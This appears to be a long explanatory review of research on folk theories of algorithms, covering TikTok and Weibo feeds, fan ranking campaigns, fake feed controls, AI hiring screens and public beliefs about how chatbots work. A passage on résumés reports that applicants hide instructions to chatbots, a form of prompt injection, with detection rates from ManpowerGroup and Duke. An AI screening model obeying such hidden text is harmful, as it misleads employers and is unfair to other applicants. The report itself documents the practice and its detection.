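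The model shows that outsiders can sometimes correct a feed that neglects a minority's interests, though it is not evidence about TikTok. When the researchers simulated this with Goodreads book data, recommendations to niche readers improved significantly. But 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books joined the simulated campaign, far more than any real campaign could expect.

People who try to train their own feeds get mixed results. Some of Li and colleagues' participants saw obvious changes after a search, but one kept seeing merchandise for the anime *Haikyuu!!* long after moving on to another series and searching for that instead. Three people switched personalisation off, and all three eventually switched it back on because the feed had become less relevant. This was one of the better tests in this literature because they could compare the feed with and without personalisation.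 Twelve participants stopped using an app or moved to another when the recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. One did so after seeing many videos about AI, and found fewer of them on returning. The break may have changed the recommendations, or there may have been less AI news that week.

People who post have their own tactics. Li and colleagues cite research in which TikTok users assumed that the time of posting and the number of hashtags affected how widely a video spread. One of the Instagram users in the 2018 interviews thought that posts got more likes after a break because the platform was pleased to see the user back. Others use "algospeak", altering spellings or swapping words to get past moderation software, for instance by writing "unalive" for "kill". Some leave out a name or subject. If the software does not screen for the word, these changes make the post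 harder to find and understand for no benefit.

A large audience can also be dangerous. In a 2022 study of transfeminine creators on TikTok, DeVito described visibility as a trap, since a video that reaches people like its maker may also reach people who hate them. These creators need a theory that predicts who will see a video as well as how many people will, because a wrong theory can expose them to hostile viewers. LGBTQ+ TikTok users have pooled their knowledge in comment sections and on other platforms, and they use hashtags to aim posts at particular audiences.

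### Fans who move rankings

Chinese pop fans organise on a much larger scale. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) spent two years with 43 organisers from 12 fan clubs and interviewed 15 ordinary members. Two of the researchers joined the daily liking, reposting and commenting, and organisers adopted some of their suggestions when planning. The fans do this work because they believe brands and television producers look at a celebrity's numbers before hiring.

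The organisers call their method "decoding". They collect the tutorials that other clubs publish, try the tactics, watch whether their own posts and comments rise, and write a tutorial for their members, usually as a picture. For example, the social network Weibo ranks comments by a measure called "heat" and does not disclose what goes into it. Fans inferred that likes, replies and the quality of the account all count, so they post many replies to the comments they want people to see.

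This tactic can backfire. According to the organisers, it works only for fans who pay for Weibo membership and have "die-hard fan" status, which requires interacting with an account on at least five of the past 30 days. Weibo may treat other fans as bots and push their comments to the bottom. Organisers share much the same theory of how Weibo works, but their advice depends on the size of the club. Clubs for Korean pop stars are small enough to restrict the tactic to members who qualify, while clubs for Chinese celebrities are too big to control, so their organisers often tell everyone to avoid it.

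Most people who carry out these instructions have no part in working out the theory behind them. Organisers estimated that 10% of a club's followers join in with routine tasks, such as liking and sharing, and 3% to 5% with complicated ones. Many members doubt that their efforts matter, so organisers use what fans call "guilt-tripping" and tell them that the idol has nobody else to rely on. Clubs also consider members' participation when they hand out benefits such as early access to concert tickets. Someone who studied only the members' behaviour might credit them with a theory of Weibo that they don't hold.

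The best evidence that some of the tactics work is that platforms have acted against them, which they would have little reason to do if the tactics had no effect. In December 2020, Weibo moved entertainment into a separate trending list after fans had repeatedly manipulated the main one. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to push songs up its chart.

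Even so, not every instruction in a tutorial has been shown to work. One organiser heard from an employee of Weibo's parent company that fans should concentrate on the post at the top of a topic. They did, the topic trended for about two hours, and the organiser declared the new tutorial a success. But many fans had been liking and reposting, so the topic might have trended whichever post they chose. Another rumour held that a video needed 100,000 plays in a day to reach the trending list on Bilibili, a video platform, but fans saw some videos reach it with fewer plays and others miss it with more. The organiser who described this to Xiao and colleagues said that the mechanism was unclear and that fans could only keep experimenting.

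### Controls that do nothing

If users can't tell which of their actions work, a platform could give them a fake control and they might not notice. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, tested this with an experimental feed and found that people were more satisfied when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed behaved unexpectedly, users often blamed themselves, even if the control was random. The researchers also found that the real controls on people's own social media did little for their satisfaction, and people often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly.

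A later, larger experiment found hardly any placebo effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro (2025), analysed responses from 762 American adults who had browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered tweets by popularity, and some had an identical slider that showed a random selection. Others had no control, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. In the earlier work, the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point.

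Only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control, which made them slightly more satisfied. Their estimated chance of giving a high rating for control rose from 8% to 12%. Follow-up tests with regular Twitter users also found small effects. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may have been useful by accident. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones, whereas people in the later experiment could scroll. If this is right, some of the satisfaction in 2018 came from having more to read.

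There is therefore only weak evidence that people enjoy useless controls, but better evidence that they struggle to recognise them. Hsu and colleagues report that participants in the original study easily found reasons why posts that contradicted a setting still fitted its purpose. We can infer little about long-term use from either finding.

### How often are the theories right?

Nobody has measured how often users' theories are right, but broad claims seem to be right more often than precise ones. Fans are right that engagement can move a ranking. Melon's and Weibo's countermeasures suggest this, and X's published formula confirms it for X's own feed. Fans are less reliable on thresholds and recipes, such as the 100,000 plays on Bilibili. Their experience gives them plenty of evidence that activity matters but little about the exact rule, which may change before they work it out.

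The belief in shadow bans is partly right in the same way. A shadow ban is an unannounced reduction in the visibility of a user's posts. In July 2018, Twitter denied that it shadow banned anyone, but it defined the term as hiding a person's posts from everyone except that person. It acknowledged in the same statement that it ranked posts lower when they came from people it judged to be acting in bad faith. The code it later published includes components for "visibility filtering". Journalists revealed in 2019 and 2020 that TikTok had censored some material and quietly suppressed other posts. Users are therefore correct that platforms reduce people's reach without telling them, and a company can truthfully deny shadow banning only by defining the term more narrowly than those users do.

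It is hard for users to tell whether they have been shadow banned. Suppose one in five of a creator's videos flops at random, for ordinary reasons such as a dull subject or a bad time of day. Over 100 videos, the creator has about a 47% chance of at least one run of three flops. If creators treat such a run as the sign of a shadow ban, almost half of those who post 100 videos without being banned will wrongly conclude that they were. A real penalty lasting three videos would look the same to the creator.

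The creator's response also tends to make the diagnosis seem right. After three flops, the next video still has an 80% chance of performing normally. If the creator has meanwhile changed some spellings, dropped a hashtag or taken a few days off, views will probably recover and the creator will credit the change. Some users switch to a new account after what they believe is a shadow ban, and then cannot find out whether the old one would have recovered.

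Acting on a theory sometimes changes the outcome. A creator who thinks that TikTok suppresses videos about disability may make vaguer ones. Viewers may then react less, and a feed that ranks by predicted reactions will show the videos to fewer people. The creator's caution would then have caused part of the drop in views. The effect can also be welcome. A student from India in the 2018 interviews noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags, began adding them to photos, and got more attention from friends back home, the intended audience. The student concluded that hashtags were the main factor in distribution on Instagram. The tactic can help even if that conclusion is wrong, and DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough" because it serves the person's goal.

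Other theories fit any outcome. When the "Not interested" button had little effect at first, one of Li and colleagues' participants decided that the platform was testing her by cutting the unwanted posts slightly to see whether she noticed. Her theory gives her a reason to keep pressing the button however long it seems to do nothing. Similarly, people who avoid a harmless word for fear of a penalty never discover their mistake, because they never post the word.

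A creator could test a theory about spelling by tossing a coin before each post to choose the ordinary or altered spelling, then comparing the views after several dozen posts. Few would want to, because if the theory is right, about half the posts will be penalised. Fan clubs could run a test more easily, since they have thousands of volunteers and could give different groups different instructions. But they want to get their idol into the rankings today, so an organiser who believes in a tutorial has good reason to give it to everyone, which leaves no group for comparison.

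## How do people act when they think software is screening them?

People have much less evidence for a theory about screening software than for one about a social media feed. Someone who posts every day sees how each post performs and can adjust. A job applicant usually gets a form letter or silence, and acting on a wrong theory may lose them a job. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications made from 2018 to 2022 to employers that used pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. Most applicants applied for only one of these jobs. Those who applied for another within 330 days had little chance to try a different approach, because pymetrics reused their results from the games that all its clients shared.

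Repeated rejection is also weaker evidence of a problem with the applicant than it seems. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended against 4% for all ten, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. Some employers shared a model, so a "no" at one guaranteed a "no" at the other. One company's software had scored the same games ten times, but an applicant might conclude that ten employers had each found something wrong.

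### Presenting oneself as analytical

Applicants get little feedback, so they rely on general ideas about what software rewards. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants and found that people who expect an AI assessor describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expect a human one.

In the pilot study, the researchers posted two advertisements for a real event-planning job on Upwork, a freelancing site. The advertisements were identical except that one said an AI would assess applications and the other said a person would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 valid applications averaged 4.41 for the AI advertisement and 4.02 for the human one. But the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and most of the 1,861 freelancers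 they invited never applied, so the mention of AI may have attracted people who were already more analytical instead of changing how applicants described themselves.

Study 1 avoided this problem by randomly assigning 513 people to an AI or a human assessor and asking them to imagine applying to a fictitious college. People assigned to the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 out of 7) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than people assigned to the human. The first difference is 0.44 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the AI group would rate their approach as more analytical than a random person from the human group would about 62% of the time.

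The effect was somewhat smaller (d = 0.30) in Study 2, which recruited a sample matching the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers first measured people's knowledge of AI, their attitudes to it, their personality and their experience of applying for jobs. Four days later, 1,166 of them returned for the main experiment. Only age made a statistically significant difference, with a stronger effect in younger people, but one such result among so many comparisons could be chance. People who did well on the test of AI knowledge did not adjust their answers significantly less than others.

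Study 3 added a group who described themselves with no mention of assessment. Among the 1,138 people who completed both rounds, this group averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for those with a human assessor and 5.85 for those with an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for a human too, but more than twice as much for an AI. Goergen and colleagues treat the unassessed answers as approximately true, and these answers are at least closer than the others to how people see themselves when they have nothing to gain.

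In the second round, at least four days later, many participants faced a different assessor. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job with an AI assessor but not with a human. Other cut-offs gave similar results. However, people's answers vary from one week to the next, so some people near the cut-off would have crossed it anyway. If everyone became more analytical by the same amount, an employer who hired the ten highest scorers would still hire the same ten, because the ranking changes only when some people adapt more than others.

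These were all ratings on a scale, which people could inflate without giving anything up. In Study 4, 1,789 people competed for a real place in a pool of research participants by ranking eight of their attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, so they could move one up only by moving another down. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes. Putting all four at the top gave a total of 10, and a random order would average 18. The median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 for those who expected a person. The effect was small, but it appeared when people had something to gain.

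The University of St.Gallen's online summary of the research, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), quotes de Bellis as saying that people become what they think AI wants and that "our humanity is lost". This is a strong conclusion to draw from shifts of about half a point or less on a seven-point scale.

### The belief behind the effect

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to the lay belief that AI rewards analytical people. In Study 1, participants rated how strongly their assessor would favour analytical over intuitive qualities. The ratings averaged 5.79 for an AI assessor and 4.19 for a human one. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through this belief. Expecting an AI raised the belief by 1.61 points, and each extra point of belief was associated with a score 0.18 points higher on the analytical scale. Multiplying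 the two gives about 0.3 points, most of the total difference of 0.41.

The researchers randomised the assessor but not the belief, so someone who had already decided to answer analytically might then say that the assessor wanted this. Studies 5a and 5b therefore tried to change the belief itself. In Study 5a, some of the 2,321 participants first had to write down reasons their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then ranked their analytical attributes no higher than people with a human assessor did. Both groups had a median total of 20, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without this exercise.

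In a preliminary test with other participants, the same exercise had closed only about half of the gap between people's beliefs about the AI and their beliefs about the human. If it did no more in the main study, something else must have contributed to the change in behaviour. Perhaps people who had just argued against their own theory became less sure what to fake.

In Study 5b, which was more forceful, participants read that it was "a misjudgment" to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, and had to write down why it might focus on them. They presented themselves as slightly less analytical than participants with a human assessor did. This shows that the effect can reverse, but the instructions came close to telling participants what to emphasise, so Study 5a is better evidence that ordinary beliefs are responsible for the effect.

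The belief that screening software rewards analytical behaviour is too general to be true or false of all such systems. The pymetrics games measured trust, altruism and willingness to take risks as well as planning and processing speed. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, so the traits that helped an applicant depended on who already worked there. When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one. Acting analytical could therefore help with one employer and hurt with another that used the same vendor.

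### Keywords, instant rejection and hidden text

People have more detailed theories about software that reads résumés. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 job seekers between June and September 2024. Several thought that employers' software looks for keywords and discards résumés that lack them. One participant used a word cloud generator to find the most frequent words in job descriptions, then used those words in cover letters. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. ChatGPT can produce a plausible list, but the list isn't based on how a particular employer has set up its system.

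The participants expected software to be fast and inflexible. One said that a perfectly qualified person could be "gone in a second" for not using a word often enough. Another thought a human recruiter would forgive a badly formatted résumé but software would not. Some believed that the software also judged layout and images. This belief especially discouraged people who could not see the layout of their own résumés, because they had no way to respond to what they thought was a reason for rejection.

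As with feeds, people learned much of this from friends. One participant found friends and fellow students more useful than the careers office, but another knew nobody who talked about looking for work on LinkedIn. People without such contacts miss both the tips and the rumours. Imteyaz and colleagues describe the keyword tactics as outsmarting employers' filters, but their interviews show only what people tried, and nobody knows whether the tactics got any résumé further.

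One participant refused to use AI in the job search, partly in the hope that employers would do the same. Others may refuse AI by dropping out. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which only about 25% of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, though, so many may have objected to the time rather than the AI.

Keyword tailoring may get a résumé past a filter, but it can make the filter less useful to the employer. *Decision Traces* (2026) compared the résumé keywords of sales agents at an insurance company with their later results. About 70% of 3,597 keywords were associated with worse results, and agents with more keywords sold slightly less. Padding is one possible reason. Another is that sales figures exist only for people the company hired, and those hired with few keywords may have had other strengths. The correlation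 is very weak (r = −0.09), so the number of keywords is almost no help in predicting how well any one agent will sell.

Some applicants add text to their résumés that software can read but a person can't see. They used to hide lists of keywords. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), hidden instructions to a chatbot became popular in 2025. These are a form of prompt injection, which means planting a command in material that a language model will read. The staffing company ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Its head of AI told The Independent that the share of all résumés was probably a "single digit percentage".

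*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports a lower figure from Duke University and its partners, who found hidden instructions in at least 1% of 200,000 résumés. The figures are compatible because ManpowerGroup counted any hidden text, while Duke counted only instructions meant to manipulate an AI. Even 1% is a lot of people willing to risk an employer finding the text. The trick also works only if the applicant is right about how the employer screens résumés. An instruction to a chatbot does nothing if the employer's software only searches for words, or if a person reads the résumé first.

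### The claim that software rejects 75% of résumés

Careers advisers often repeat that applicant tracking systems, the programs employers use to store and sort applications, reject 75% of résumés before a human sees them. The Telfer School of Management's *Beating the Bots*, a page for students at the University of Ottawa, calls this an estimate and gives it as a reason to learn how the software works.

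In *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*, the human resources consultant Assaf (2020) traced the figure through a chain of articles that cited each other or no source. The chain ended at Preptel, a company that sold help with job applications and closed in August 2013, and Assaf found no study behind the figure. An early version appears in CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems*, which attributes it to Preptel without explaining how the company arrived at it. By 2014, Fortune had told a reader, in *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace*, that the figure probably came from a Preptel "study".

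The claim also changed as people repeated it. The CIO article stated that the systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview", and explained that the software ranks candidates so recruiters can start with the top ten. A low rank could ruin someone's chances without any automatic rejection. In later versions of the claim, the software rejects the résumé or no human ever reads it.

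The CIO article contained one piece of real evidence, a test in which the research firm Bersin & Associates wrote an ideal résumé for a clinical scientist and submitted it to a leading tracking system. The software missed several degrees, lost one of the jobs because the date came before the employer's name, and scored the résumé as only 43% relevant. This was a single test of old software, but it shows that formatting could matter.

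### What recruiters do

Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?* reports interviews with 25 American recruiters in September and October 2025. Only two said their system automatically rejected people based on the content of their résumés, such as when a résumé matched less than 75% of the job description. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share of recruiters with such a system could be from about 1% to 26%. Most of the recruiters did use "knockout" questions, which can automatically reject people who lack a work permit, a licence or a degree. One recruiter estimated that a question about residence and visas eliminated about 30% of applicants for technical roles.

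Many of the other résumés go unread because recruiters receive too many. Recruiters described openings with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 applicants, and some stopped reading once they had enough good candidates. About half said that applying early helps. An applicant with a theory about keywords would spend the evening rewording a résumé, when sending it that day might be better.

Both the claim and the denials have commercial backers. Assaf points out that the 75% figure helps résumé writers sell their services. Enhancv sells a résumé builder, and its article recommends the company's own templates. HiringThing sells tracking software, and its article *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants* says that "There is no algorithm" and that people do the rejecting. The article quotes Assaf as saying that a person reviews most if not all résumés, which is hard to reconcile with recruiters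 who stop after the first few hundred.

Employers themselves admit to losing good candidates. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed American, British and German executives. Nearly all who had a recruitment system (over 90%) used it to filter or rank applicants, and 88% agreed that qualified people were screened out because their résumés did not match the job description exactly. HiringThing reasonably blames the employers who choose the criteria, but the effect on a rejected applicant is the same whoever is responsible.

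Part of the dispute is about what counts as rejection. Oregon State University's *Why You Didn’t Hear Back* (2025) argues that when software ranks a résumé so low that nobody opens it, the software has in practice rejected it. Bommasani and colleagues take the same view of pymetrics, whose software did not recommend 41.8% of applications on average. They count this as rejection because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications, too many for people to review by hand. If a recruiter would have read an application had the software ranked it higher, then the software affected the outcome, even though a person made the shortlist and no rule rejected anyone.

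Applicants are therefore right that people often never read their applications and that software is part of the reason. They have no good evidence for the 75% figure, and they probably pay too much attention to secret keywords and too little to knockout questions and timing. In Imteyaz and colleagues' interviews, the participant who refused to use AI had one of the better theories. This person feared that software would discard everyone who said they did not drive, which is how a knockout question works.

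### What applicants would accept

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) reported a conjoint experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. The systems' features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system.

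| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first, then a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
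| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Respondents valued an appeal about as much in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as in one that wrongly rejects 10%. If they valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in the system that makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect. They acknowledge that respondents may instead have doubted that appeals would work in such a bad system, which would also explain the result.

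We can learn more about applicants' theories from the first and third rows. When AI makes suggestions and a human decides, the human can see every application. When AI screens first, the human sees only those that pass, which is what Imteyaz and colleagues' participants complained about. Yet the job seekers preferred the first arrangement by only 3 points, and by no more when the system made more mistakes. They may have cared mainly that a human made the final decision, or they may not have noticed that when AI screens first, the human never sees the applicants it rejects.

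The choices were hypothetical, and the features required nothing of respondents, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Real applicants also don't know a system's error rate. Respondents rated their willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 out of 5) higher than the legitimacy of the practice (2.85), so a steady supply of applicants doesn't prove that they approve of it.

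People may feel differently about software in other settings. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment about loan applications in which adding a human supervisor did not make the decision seem fairer, although people valued explanations and the chance to contest it. The experiment measured opinions about an imagined loan, so it doesn't show whether borrowers change their behaviour for an algorithm as job applicants do.

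### Telling applicants that AI is judging them

Employers increasingly tell applicants that AI will assess them, in some places because the law requires it. Goergen and colleagues' results imply that announcing this without explaining what the AI looks for changes the behaviour the employer is trying to measure, because applicants rely on the lay belief instead. If an employer switches from human to AI assessment halfway through a recruitment round and announces it, the later applicants will seem slightly more analytical than the earlier ones, even if they are the same sort of people.

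Telling people that a human will make the final decision only partly offsets the effect of AI screening. In Study 6, some of the 2,370 participants learned that AI would handle the first stages and a person would make the final decision. Their median total on the ranking task was 19, halfway between the medians for participants who expected only an algorithm (18) or only a person (20).

Applicants may also adjust their behaviour when employers don't say whether an algorithm will assess them. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a game-based assessment by the company Equalture without being told who or what would judge their performance. Their guesses averaged 4.69 on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm). Those who suspected an algorithm more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.12).

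An employer could instead tell applicants what the system measures. None of the twelve studies tested this, and the result probably depends on how easy the measure is to fake. Applicants who know that software will run their code and check the output can improve their score only by writing better code. But if they know that the software gives higher scores to people who call themselves intuitive, they will call themselves intuitive, which replaces one distortion with another.

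## What do people think a chatbot is doing when it answers?

People can ask a chatbot how it works, which they can't do with a feed or a screening system, although its answer might be wrong. They seldom seem to think of asking. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot, and none asked it how it produced its answers. The students relied on theories they already had, most often that a chatbot is a kind of search engine.

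### A database, a script or a guess

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what happens when someone asks a tool such as ChatGPT a question. Of these, 45% thought the tool looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% thought it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. The other 6% believed that a person in the background writes each answer. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of the data published on Punya Mishra's website, found that regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database.

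The margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for users alone. If "regular users" means the 30% or so who used chatbots at least sometimes, their margin was roughly 6 points. Users could therefore have a small advantage that the survey missed, but not a large one. Frequent users were, however, more likely to answer correctly when asked how AI learns. Overall, 39% of respondents knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for it and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions.

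About half of the respondents (51%) knew that a "hallucination" is something the AI has made up. This may understate what people know, because the question tested jargon. Someone who has caught ChatGPT inventing a book title could still guess, as 21% did, that the word refers to images in the AI's mind.

The database theory could lead people to both overestimate and underestimate chatbots. If a chatbot looks up stored answers, its facts should be reliable, but it should be useless for a problem nobody has solved before. Someone who believes this might trust an invented reference and never think to ask for help with an unusual bug in a program. The survey had no questions about what people expected chatbots to be able to do, so it can't confirm this.

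The theory is also partly right, because many chatbots can search the web. When they do, part of the process is a lookup, although the model still writes the answer. The "correct" answer to the survey question therefore describes the model better than the whole product.

People who use AI a lot tend to think they understand it. Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Of those surveyed, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but respondents correctly judged an average of only 48% of 12 statements about it, about what they would get by guessing. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49%. One of the researchers concluded that use appears to raise confidence much faster than knowledge,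 but confident people may also be quicker to start using AI.

The media do little to help people understand how chatbots produce answers. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Few explained that these models generate their text. When they mentioned risks, they mostly described cases of bad information. A reader who learns only that a chatbot gave a patient wrong advice could easily conclude that its database was out of date.

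### The chatbot as a search engine

Seymour and colleagues gave 20 participants two tasks to do with Microsoft's Copilot: researching the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planning a day out. Most were women in their twenties, and nearly all had used other chatbots. The most common theory was that Copilot runs a web search and summarises the results. This is roughly right, because Copilot retrieves results from the Bing search engine and the model bases its answer on them. Copilot also displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while participants waited.

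Participants also applied other beliefs about search engines to Copilot. They agreed that it favoured popular information, but disagreed about whether this meant the most-visited pages, the top search results or the facts that most sources repeated. Some suspected that companies had paid to appear in the answers. Many also expected the same question to get the same answer later if the sources had not changed, but these products usually choose words with some randomness.

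Participants' beliefs also affected how they wrote their questions. Those who thought a detailed question produces a detailed answer included as much detail as they could. Others believed that Copilot misses details in long questions, so they split theirs into several short ones. Some wrote as they would to a person because they thought Copilot responded like one. When the results were poor, participants often blamed their own wording, much as users of the experimental feed in *The illusion of control* blamed themselves. As with FeedVis, some may have formed their beliefs only because an interviewer asked for an explanation.

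The search theory most clearly affected whether participants checked answers. They took the links beside an answer as evidence that it was accurate, and usually saw no need to open them. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a link and found a course with "thyme" in its name about talking to people in distress. The participant had judged the answer correct because it sounded logical, but then began to wonder about it.

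Many said they would check answers on important matters with a search engine. This should catch a fact the model has invented. It is less useful if Copilot has repeated a mistake from a popular web page, because the search may lead to the same page.

Participants did not connect chatbots with feeds. They called Copilot "AI" but said that TikTok had an "algorithm". They felt that the algorithm already knew what they liked, whereas they had to tell Copilot everything. People who have spent years working out how a feed responds to them may therefore not apply any of what they learned to a chatbot.

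### Slogans that are partly true

Experts have folk theories of chatbots too, and some began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the size of language models, the origins of their data and the harms of human-like text. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with data compression. In Lin's view, such phrases became folk theories when people, including researchers and officials, reused them as complete descriptions of the systems.

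Lin analyses six misconceptions. Three are that models can produce only the average of the internet, that they remember everything or nothing about their users, and that training on human ratings adds a removable filter to a neutral core. The other three bear most directly on capability.

| Misconception | What is true | What it confuses | Error that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just autocomplete" | Training teaches the model to predict the next token | How the model was trained and what the finished product does | Overlooking what the product can do, especially with tools |
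| "Only memorised text" | Models reproduce some passages word for word | Information in the weights, text in the current conversation and documents stored elsewhere | Treating every answer as a copy, and so missing both new combinations and the real cases of copying |
| "Thinks like a human" or "understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at a task and being an agent with beliefs and aims | Crediting the model with intentions, or dismissing what it can do |

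The claim about memorised text is the easiest to test, because a researcher can set a problem that has no published answer. Lin cites AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes solutions and a separate program scores them. On 67 mathematical problems, it found the best known solution in most cases and improved on several, and it can't have copied those improvements. The scoring program also contributed to these results, though, and the method works best when a computer can check the answers.

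Lin takes a middle position on the third misconception, arguing that models have functional understanding, meaning they can use information appropriately across many tasks, but no unified beliefs or intentions. Lin would reserve words such as "belief" for carefully specified functions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use the word in roughly this way, inferring a belief from a model's outputs and testing how well the belief predicts them. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better as capability rises. This doesn't show that a model experiences anything, but someone who says "ChatGPT thinks the museum is shut on Mondays" may be making a sensible prediction about what it will put in an itinerary.

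Lin also looked for the misconceptions in the AI policies that the academic publisher SAGE and two psychology associations had in April 2026. Lin found examples of all of them except the one about a removable filter. The best example is a statement by SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science (APS) that AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The statement treats such thinking as all or nothing and doesn't name a task that could be used to test the claim.

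Other examples are less convincing. The APS warns that models can generate text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin takes this as a sign that the APS sees models as mere text generators, but the APS claims only that this can happen, which is true. SAGE's caution that some models may have learned nothing after a certain year is also accurate for models without search. A folk theory may lie behind these warnings, but ordinary legal caution could also explain them.

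The wording may not have mattered much in practice. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required authors to disclose AI use. Few authors did, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without.

### What "it predicts the next word" leaves open

People who call chatbots autocomplete are often arguing that a language model can't reason, discover anything or do a skilled job because it only predicts the next word. That premise is roughly true, but the argument also assumes that nothing that predicts words could do these things, and that assumption needs defending.

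Suppose a text ends with "48,217 × 73,906 =". To predict correctly what comes next, a model has to produce the digits of the product. There are about 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, far too many for all the answers to appear in ordinary text, so a model that reliably got them right would have to be calculating somehow. But a model trained to predict text might still get most of them wrong, so we would have to test it to find out.

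"Predicts" is also a loose description of a finished chatbot. Once the developer has adjusted the model using example answers and human ratings, its probabilities favour the answers that raters preferred and no longer estimate how an ordinary text would continue. The model still produces one token at a time, but knowing this explains very little about the content of its answers.

Tools widen the gap between what a model was trained to do and what the product can do. A model on its own can answer a question about a gene only from what training left in its weights. If the product is connected to a genetics database, the model can write a query and use the result. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which gave an older OpenAI model access to such databases. The model was still predicting tokens, but GeneGPT scored 0.83 out of 1 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without tools scored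 between 0 and 0.44.

The way people work with a model also matters, and the effects in two trials could not have been worked out from how GPT-4 was trained. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors who could consult it scored only 2 points higher. In a later trial using the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors working this way were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources.

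*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) defends research on model behaviour along similar lines, arguing that next-token prediction explains a mechanism but not the finding. In its experiment, the models' confidence and the length of their explanations changed systematically with the variable under study. This refutes only a crude version of the objection, that models produce equally plausible text whatever the context. Few sceptics would claim this, since a good predictor of text should respond to context.

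The next-word description is still useful as a warning. A model trained to produce likely text can produce a plausible reference to an article that doesn't exist, and people who know this have a reason to check. But they can't use the description to estimate how often this happens, which depends on the product and the task.

### Machines, tools and companions

Many critics also object to words such as "thinks" and "hallucinates" because these attribute human abilities to software and may lead people to expect too much of it. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people say "thinking" and "reading" because they lack clear words for how chatbots process information. People who use these words may therefore not believe that a chatbot has a mind.

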